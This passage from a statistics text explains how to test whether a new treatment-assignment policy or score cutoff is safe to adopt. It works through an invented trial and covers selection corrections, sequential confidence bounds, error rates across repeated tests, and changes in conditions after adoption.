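| Bonferroni | 54% | 0.036 | 63% | 0.050 |
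| Split, 25% for the choice | 51% | 0.051 | 47% | 0.046 |
| Split, 75% for the choice | 21% | 0.018 | 21% | 0.017 |
| SNPL | 20% | 0.024 | 19% | 0.021 |

Cho and colleagues' formulas suggest that the noise was far too large for the screen to tell good policies from bad ones. The outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so no gain can be larger than 1. With 12,000 cases, ten places on the short list and ε√n = 0.1, the noise on each finite-sample bound has a scale of about 29. Reducing that to 0.1 would take about a billion cases. The large-sample version adds even more noise. Cho and colleagues give a different explanation, which is that they designed SNPL for weak signals and long lists of policies.

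Unless the researchers' code used less noise than the paper describes, SNPL was picking ten policies almost at random, mostly from near the start of the list, and then testing them properly. That would explain why its pass rate in the simulation stayed near 20% regardless of the number of candidates. In the text-message study, many of the 2,949 policies were probably good, because the researchers had built them from more than a million other cases. Ten arbitrary policies may therefore have been enough to include a good one, and the correction had to cover only those ten.

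An analyst could get the same benefit by fixing ten policies before looking at the test data. That needs no noise and leaves the whole error limit for the test. Cho and colleagues did not try this, so their study doesn't show that the noisy screen itself is useful.

### Correcting for having picked the winner

Another approach is to choose the cutoff with the largest estimate and adjust its bound for the fact that it won. Kübler, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, explain why this can control the error. The probability of a false pass is the sum, over all the worse cutoffs, of

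Pr(the cutoff wins) × Pr(it passes, given that it won).

If the second factor is never above γ, the total is never above γ either. An ordinary test limits how often a cutoff passes across all samples, but a cutoff passes more often in the samples where it is chosen.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed bounds of this kind in *Inference on Winners*, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) summarises. Their calculation conditions on which policy won and, for normal estimates, also holds fixed the part of the data uncorrelated with the winning estimate. The winning estimate then follows a normal distribution with its lower part cut off, because the policy would not have won with a lower estimate.

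With all 12,500 cases in the invented trial, the top 30% has the highest estimated gain, 0.0218, just ahead of 0.0204 for the top 20%. Given the rest of the data, the top 30% would have ranked first only with an estimate above 0.0176, which is 1.80 standard errors above zero. Its estimate is 2.22 standard errors above zero. If the true gain were zero, an estimate above 1.80 standard errors would also reach 2.22 about 36% of the time, so the p-value is 0.36, compared with 0.013 in an ordinary test. The lower bound is about −0.047, whereas the simultaneous bound was 0.0010.

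The critical value for the winner depends on how low its estimate could have been without losing:

| Lowest winning estimate (standard errors) | Critical value |
|---|---|
| Far below zero | 1.645 |
| 0 | 1.96 |
| 0.42 | 2.12 |
| 1.00 | 2.41 |
| 1.80 | 2.91 |

For five nested cutoffs like these, the conditional bound is tighter than the simultaneous one only if the winner could have won with an estimate below 0.42 standard errors. Both *Valuing Winners* and *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) warn that the conditional bound is very loose when the winner barely beats the runner-up. Such near-ties are likely among cutoffs because the gain usually changes slowly near its peak.

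Part of the problem is that the conditional guarantee is stronger than a safety test needs. It holds separately for each cutoff that might be chosen. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) contrasts it with a marginal guarantee, which averages over all the cutoffs that might be chosen. The safety definition requires only a marginal guarantee.

Andrews and colleagues also proposed a hybrid method that gives up the conditional guarantee. As *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes it, the method uses the conditional interval when the signal is strong and simultaneous intervals otherwise. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a one-sided version, which is the form a safety test needs. This version uses a small part of the error limit for very cautious simultaneous lower bounds, and the rest for a conditional bound that assumes the cautious ones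 hold. The result can't fall below the cautious bound. With 0.5% of a 5% limit used for the first step, the lower bound for the top 30% is about −0.007, which is much better than −0.047 but still fails the test. If one cutoff were far ahead of the others, the critical value would be about 1.68.

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, start from simultaneous inference and focus its precision on the winner and the candidates close behind it, without conditioning on the winner. They also avoid dividing the error limit. The hybrid method does divide it, so it can never exactly match an ordinary interval. Their method should help most when a long list has one clear winner, and least when several candidates are nearly tied.

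These methods produce a bound or an interval, and the analyst makes the decision. Any of them becomes a safety test if the analyst adopts the winning cutoff only when its lower bound is above zero. If the winning cutoff fails, though, the test can't be used to approve the second-best one.

### Policy Learning with Confidence

Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, compute simultaneous lower bounds for the values of all the policies, choose the policy with the largest bound, and report that bound. In large samples, the chosen policy's value is at least the reported bound with probability at least 1 − γ.

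The rule avoids policies whose estimates are high but noisy. In one application, the researchers divided a budget among American social programmes for adults, using estimates of each programme's benefit per dollar of net government cost. A package of support services had the highest estimate, $1.39, but its standard error was $1.11 and its lower bound was −$2.14. The rule put 97% of the money into health insurance for single adults, which had an estimate of $1.16 and a standard error of $0.04. The lower bound for the chosen mix of programmes was $1.04.

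The paper also proves a limit on how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. If the analyst picks the policy with the largest estimate, this limit grows with the largest standard error among the policies. Under the new rule, it depends on the standard error of the best policy, which may be much smaller.

When the rule is used on policy values, it always recommends a policy, so it is not a safety test. One of the paper's examples is a trial that paid cycle-rickshaw drivers in India to stay sober. Drivers would work an estimated 90.3% of days under the chosen policy, with a lower bound of 85.8%. That bound is below the 89.1% estimated for the control policy, so it is not evidence that the chosen policy is better.

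An analyst can fix this by replacing each value with the gain over the baseline and keeping the baseline on the list. The baseline's gain over itself is known to be zero, so its lower bound is also zero, and the rule selects it unless another candidate has a lower bound above zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues give the formulas for gains, although their trial examples use values. With gains, this is the rule Schweisthal and colleagues use for Best-of-N sampling. In the invented trial with all 12,500 cases, the rule selects the top 20%.

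For long lists, the paper offers an optional first step that reduces the influence of clearly inferior policies on the critical value. In an example with one good policy and 99 much worse ones, this lowers the critical value from 3.28 to 1.70. But a policy has to be very far behind to count as clearly inferior, by about 11.6 standard errors when there are three equally precise, independent estimates. If no policy is that far behind, the first step wastes a little of the error limit, and the critical value for three policies rises from 2.12 to 2.16. The five estimates in the invented trial are all within two standard errors of one another, so the step would not help there. The analyst also has to decide before seeing the data whether to include the step.

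### The Cram method

Jia, Imai and Li (2024), in *The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation*, alternate between learning and testing:

1. Divide the data at random into batches.
2. Learn a policy from the first batch, and estimate its gain over the baseline from all the other batches.
3. Add the second batch to the first, learn a new policy, and estimate its gain over the previous policy from the batches that remain.
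4. Continue until only one batch remains for testing, and add up the estimated gains.
5. Learn the final policy from all the data.

Each comparison uses only cases that neither policy was built on, so the winner's curse does not inflate it. The sum of the comparisons estimates the final policy's gain over the baseline. It omits the last change to the policy, made when the final batch is added, because no cases remain to test it. The policy must therefore change less and less as the data accumulate. Jia and colleagues call this stabilisation and provide a way to impose it on any learning algorithm.

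Suppose the analyst divides the invented trial into five batches of 2,500 cases and always picks the cutoff with the largest estimated gain. After the first batch, the analyst picks the top 40%, whose estimated gain in the other 10,000 cases is 0.017. If the analyst switches to the top 30% after the second batch, and the estimated gain from switching is 0.004 in the remaining 7,500 cases, the total estimated gain is 0.021. If the choice then stays at the top 30%, every later difference is exactly zero.

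In simulations with 77 ways of generating the data, the Cram method's standard errors were more than 40% smaller than those from splitting the data. Jia and colleagues compare this to tripling the size of the test set, which suggests that they tested on a third of the data or less when they split it. The improvement would be much smaller for someone choosing a single cutoff, who can already test on 80% of the data. The more useful benefit would be a better cutoff, since the final choice uses all the data.

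The method gives an estimate and a large-sample confidence interval for the gain of one learned policy. Cho and colleagues object that it provides only intervals and does not ensure that the final policy is safe. With a single outcome, the analyst can address this by applying the usual safety test to the lower end of the interval. The stabilisation condition is a bigger concern, because when no cutoff has a real gain, the cutoff with the largest estimate can keep changing as batches arrive. An analyst using the method as a safety test should therefore force the choice to settle.

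## What the error limit does and does not promise

With a 5% error limit, the whole procedure, from data to decision, adopts a worse policy at most 5% of the time. The chance that an adopted policy is worse can be higher than 5%, because it also depends on how many of the proposed changes are good and how often the good ones pass.

### Mistakes among the policies adopted

Suppose a company tests 100 proposals, 80 harmful and 20 helpful. At a 5% error rate, 4 of the harmful proposals pass. If helpful proposals pass 30% of the time, 6 of those pass too. The company then adopts 10 proposals, and 4 of them (40%) are harmful, even though each test met the 5% error limit.

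Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, give the general formula. If a share p of the proposals help, and each of those passes with probability b, the share of mistakes among adoptions is approximately

(1 − p)γ / ( (1 − p)γ + p × b ).

| Proposals that help | Chance that a helpful one passes | Mistakes among adoptions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 76% |
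| 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 72% | 22% |
| 30% | 85% | 12% |

Shares this high also occur in practice. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) reports that Berman and Van den Bulte found that up to 25% of significant results in A/B tests were false when practitioners tested at the 5% level without a correction. In the paper's own simulations, where 80% of changes had no effect, the share of significant results that were false reached 50%.

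A stricter limit prevents some harmful adoptions, but it also blocks helpful ones. Lowering γ to 1% in the example cuts harmful adoptions from 4 to 0.8 and helpful ones from 6 to about 2.3, so the share of adoptions that are mistakes falls only from 40% to 26%. To reduce that share to 5% by tightening the limit further, the company would need a critical value of about 4.2, and a helpful proposal would then pass about once in a thousand tests. Four times as much data at the original limit would reduce the share to 22% and raise helpful adoptions to 14 or 15.

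The 40% is also a worst case, because a harmful proposal passes 5% of the time only if it does almost no harm. If each harmful proposal did as much harm as each helpful one did good, an average of only about 0.2 of the 80 harmful proposals would pass, and mistakes would make up about 4% of adoptions.

Some statisticians directly control the share of mistakes among adoptions, which they call the false discovery rate. For a single decision in which a company adopts at most one policy, this rate equals the chance of adopting a worse policy, but the two differ over many decisions. *A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control* (2017) considers the familywise error rate far too strict for a large and unknown number of tests. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) replies that false discovery rates suit product experiments less well than genomics, where researchers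 test thousands of hypotheses and expect many real effects. It bases the choice between the two error rates on how serious each kind of error is and how many changes are likely to work.

A company can estimate p from its own past experiments. Schultzberg and Frånberg say a reliable estimate needs about 200 of them. The record has to include the failures, because keeping only significant results pushes the estimate towards 100%.

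### How large a loss can be

The error limit counts passing a policy with a tiny loss and passing a disastrous one as one error each, but policies with larger losses pass less often. In the invented trial, with the ordinary critical value, a policy for the top 20% passes 5% of the time if its true gain is just below zero, 1.4% of the time if it loses 0.005, and 0.3% of the time if it loses 0.010. Multiplying each loss by its chance of passing gives an average loss of at most 0.00007 per person, whatever the true loss is. *Test & Roll* (2018) makes the same point about marketing tests, where wrong choices are most likely when the options are nearly equal and the choice matters least for profit.

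This reassurance depends on the sample size and on the normal approximation. A policy that loses 0.020 passes 1.8% of the time with 400 test cases, compared with 0.005% of the time with 10,000. If the harm is rare and severe, the sample may contain no harmed cases.

Instead of limiting the error rate, some A/B testing platforms stop a test once the expected loss from choosing the better-looking version falls below a tolerance. When Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated changes with no effect, this rule led to adopting the new version 49.9% of the time. It had the lowest average loss only when adopting a useless change caused almost no loss.

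A limit can also apply to an average across patients. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) considers a study of less intensive cancer care that should enrol only patients with a low risk of an adverse event, say 10% within three months. One method picks a cutoff on predicted survival so that the true risk among selected patients exceeds 10% only with a small, chosen probability. A second method keeps the rate at 10% on average, so it can be higher in a particular group of patients. The second method usually selects more patients, but its guarantee is weaker, especially when it selects few.

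The gain is an average, so a policy can pass while it harms a subgroup. Suppose treatment helps three quarters of the top 20% by 0.16 and harms the other quarter by 0.08. The average effect is 0.10 and the gain is 0.020, the same as if everyone in the top 20% gained 0.10. About 500 of the 10,000 test cases are in the harmed group. The standard error of their average effect is 0.089, which is larger than the harm, so even an analyst who looked at them separately would probably miss it.

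### Requiring a margin or guarding a second outcome

A new cutoff may cost money to introduce, so a gain just above zero may not be worth having. The analyst can choose a margin m in advance and adopt the cutoff only if L(c) is above m. The error limit then applies to policies whose gain is m or less. With m = 0.005, the top 20% in the invented trial still passes an ordinary test, since its lower bound is 0.0053. But the margin lowers this policy's chance of passing from 72% to 51% if its true gain is 0.020.

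To guard a second outcome, the analyst adopts the cutoff only if the main outcome's lower bound is above zero and the guarded outcome's lower bound is above −ε, where ε is the largest acceptable loss. Each bound can use the full error limit γ, because a policy whose true effect on either outcome is at or below its threshold can pass only if that outcome's lower bound is above the true effect, which happens with probability at most γ.

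The choice of ε matters a great deal. Suppose the policy for the top 20% has no effect at all on the guarded outcome, which is as noisy as the main one:

| Tolerated loss (ε) | Chance of passing the guard |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.010 | 30% |
| 0.020 | 72% |
| 0.030 | 96% |

When the tolerance is zero, a harmless policy fails the test 95% of the time because the data are not enough to show that it is harmless. The same problem arises with SNPL, which also protects several outcomes, when it allows no loss.

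*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) defines an acceptable update as one that is no more than ε worse on any outcome and better on at least one. If the improvement can be on any outcome, a useless update has several chances to look better by luck. The analyst then has to correct the improvement tests for multiple testing, or name the main outcome in advance.

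### Testing again every month

The error limit applies to each test separately, so the chance of at least one false pass grows with repeated testing. If a company tests a new proposal on fresh data every month at a 5% limit, and none of the proposals helps, that chance can reach 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%, over a year.

Tolerated losses can also add up, even when no test makes an error. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng and colleagues describe software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point. An update that lowers sensitivity by 1 point and raises specificity by 0.1 is acceptable, and so is a later one that lowers specificity by 1 point and raises sensitivity by 0.1. After both, each measure is 0.9 points lower. After twelve updates that alternate in this way, sensitivity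 is 81.6% and specificity is 83.6%.

Comparing each update with the original version prevents this slide, but a new version can then pass even if it is worse than the current one. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules with no limit on errors over time. Their proposed rules use alpha-investing, in which each test uses part of an error budget and each approval adds some back. These rules controlled bio-creep while approving nearly as many good updates. The simulations assumed a population that does not change.

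The incremental version of High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), which Thomas and colleagues call Daedalus, keeps a list of policies that have passed, starting with the initial policy. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the policy on the list with the best estimated performance, record a new batch of data, and divide it between the selection data and the test data.
2. Choose one candidate and test it, as in ordinary HCPI.
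3. If the candidate passes and also looks better than every policy on the list, add it and discard the test data.

The test guarantees that, in each round, the chance of adding a policy below the required performance level is at most δ. Over k rounds, the chance of adding at least one such policy is at most kδ, which is 60% for twelve rounds with δ = 5%. A candidate worse than the current policy can also pass, unless the user raises the required level after each improvement.

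Working in rounds helps because better policies produce more useful data. On the Mountain Car problem, with 200 recorded runs and t-test or bootstrap bounds, a single round of HCPI reached a score of about 0.6 out of 1. Repeated rounds with the variant that keeps its old test data, which has no safety proof, reached between 0.7 and 0.86.

To limit the total error, the analyst can spread one budget over all the tests. *EvoSteer* (2026), a paper on systems that keep updating themselves, gives test number j a share of

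γ / ( j(j + 1) ).

These shares never add up to more than γ, however many tests follow. With γ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the twelfth 0.03%, with critical values of 1.96, 2.39 and 3.41. A policy for the top 20% with a true gain of 0.020 would pass 61% of the time as the first proposal but 12% of the time as the twelfth. If the company knows it will run twelve tests, it can give each an equal share, and the policy would then pass 34% of the time wherever it came in the order.

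Reusing one test set adds another problem because the developer learns from each result. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) reduces this problem by revealing only whether each proposal passed. The developer's possible proposals then form a tree that branches on each pass or fail. With three tests, there is one possible first proposal, two second ones and four third ones, so a correction has to cover only seven proposals. The paper's procedures also use the strong correlation between successive versions of a model.

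### Bounds that hold at every moment

In the monthly example, each test is of a new proposal. An analyst may instead test the same proposal repeatedly as data arrive and stop as soon as it passes. In Schultzberg and Frånberg's simulation, checking after every new observation, up to 5,000 in each group, raised the error rate from 5% to 30.3%.

If the analyst plans the number of looks, a larger critical value solves the problem. Five equally spaced looks at one candidate require 2.12, the same value as five equally spaced nested cutoffs. If the analyst wants to look at any time and stop for any reason, the lower bounds have to form a confidence sequence, which satisfies

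Pr[ L_t ≤ τ at every sample size t ] ≥ 1 − γ.

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, build such bounds from an imaginary betting game. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the gain is v. If x_i is the contribution of case i to the estimated gain, the sceptic's money after t cases is

K_t(v) = (1 + λ_1(x_1 − v)) × ... × (1 + λ_t(x_t − v)).

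The sceptic sets each stake λ_i before seeing case i and never bets so much that the total could become negative. If the true gain really is v, every bet is fair. A player in a fair game who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. With γ = 5%, the analyst therefore rules out v once K_t(v) reaches 20, and the lower bound is the smallest value still standing. (The full method also places a second bet, which makes the bounds tighter.)

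Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas use the bounds for "gated deployment". The company keeps running the current policy and uses its data to update the bounds on the new policy's gain. It switches to the new policy once the lower bound is above zero and drops it if the upper bound falls below zero. They tried this with two classifiers of handwritten digits whose accuracy differed by about 17 percentage points. With a 1% error limit, the bounds identified the better classifier after 657 cases. An ordinary A/B test with similar bounds needed only 440, but half of those cases went through the new policy, which could have been the worse one.

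Gated deployment needs some randomness in the current policy. In the experiment, every possible action had a probability of at least 1%. A company with a strict score cutoff would have to randomise some decisions around that cutoff.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to data from a system that changes its own treatment probabilities as it learns. The analyst also doesn't need to know the largest possible weight to use its bounds. That helps when, for example, most people have a weight of 5 but a small high-risk group has a weight of 1,000.

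Bounds that hold at every moment are wider. For one common version, Schultzberg and Frånberg's formula implies that an estimate must be at least 3.03 standard errors from zero, even at the sample size where the bound is tightest. A single two-sided 5% test needs 1.96. They also compared an always-valid method with a design of 14 planned looks, using up to 1,000 people per group:

| | Always valid | 14 planned looks |
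|---|---|---|
| Average interval width at stopping | 0.521 | 0.395 |
| Found the true effect | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| Average people per group when it did | 392 | 430 |
| False positive rate | 1.3% | 5.1% |

Planned looks seem better when the company knows how long the test can run. The always-valid method is more useful when the company doesn't know this, or when the effect may be much larger than expected. In *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, Molitor (2026) measured how much less data a search for the best of ten policies needs when it can stop early. Compared with a fixed design, the search needed about 20% less data when the best policy's lead was 25% larger than planned, and 60 to 80% less when the lead was two to three times the planned size.

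Molitor gives each of m policies an error share of γ/m, so the analyst can watch them all at once. In data from a misinformation experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria, the bounds ruled out two of eight policies after about 1,000 users. They ruled out the control policy after about 13,000, which means at least one other policy was better than doing nothing.

### When conditions change after adoption

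All these guarantees apply to the population and system that produced the data, and they may not hold for others. For example, the answer selector of Terven and colleagues failed on a new question set. Sesia and Svetnik explicitly assume that future patients come from the same population as past ones. Molitor assumes that each policy's value stays constant, but warns that it can change if the population changes, a treatment works only while it is new, or people tire of it. According to Thomas and colleagues, companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day because of such changes.

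If only the mix of known groups changes, the analyst can reweight the data. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) multiplies each case's contribution by its group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the data. If a group makes up 10% of the data but 40% of the future population, its cases get a weight of 4 and all others get 0.67. With equal noise in both groups, the test needs about twice as many cases as it would without reweighting. Reweighting does not help if the treatment has become less effective within a group.

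Waudby-Smith and colleagues' bounds remain valid when the gain changes over time, but they cover the average gain so far. If a policy gains 0.03 a month for nine months and then loses 0.02 a month for three, the average over the year is still a gain of 0.0175 a month. An analyst has to start a new sequence of bounds on recent data to find out whether the policy works now.

An analyst can allow for some decline in advance by requiring a margin. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, if outcomes might shift by up to α after data collection, the policy with the best worst case maximises value with a bonus of α/2 for not committing to either treatment. When the effects are known, this means committing only where the effect is larger than α. Similarly, for a cutoff, if the average effect among the top 20% could fall by 0.02, the gain could fall by 0.004, so the analyst would require a lower bound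 above 0.004.

Updating the scoring model can change the policy even if the cutoff stays the same. Suppose the company adopts a cutoff that treats the top 20%, and a new model then gives everyone higher scores, so the same cutoff treats the top 50%. Even if the ranking stays the same, the estimated gain in the invented trial falls from 0.020 to 0.010, and the ordinary lower bound falls from 0.005 to −0.013. Fixing the share of people treated instead of the score avoids this problem, but a new model may also rank different people at the top. Feng and colleagues consider every modified model a separate candidate that needs its own approval.

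People may also respond to the cutoff. A student who knows that a certain test score brings a loan may retake the test until the score is high enough, and a doctor may order extra tests for a patient just below a cutoff. A trial that assigns treatment at random gives nobody a reason to do this, so its data cannot show the effect. If this behaviour leads to treatment for another 5% of the population, and treatment lowers their outcomes by 0.1 on average, a gain of 0.020 falls to 0.015. Feng and colleagues write that the results of a blood test for cancer will probably change what patients and doctors do, so it may no longer be possible to measure how accurate the test is.

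To detect such changes, the company can keep handling a random 10% of cases under the old policy. This is less precise than an even split. With 10,000 new cases, the standard error for the top 20% would be 0.015 instead of 0.009. If the gain had turned into a loss of 0.020, a single test for harm at the 5% level would detect it 38% of the time with 10,000 cases and 85% of the time with 40,000.
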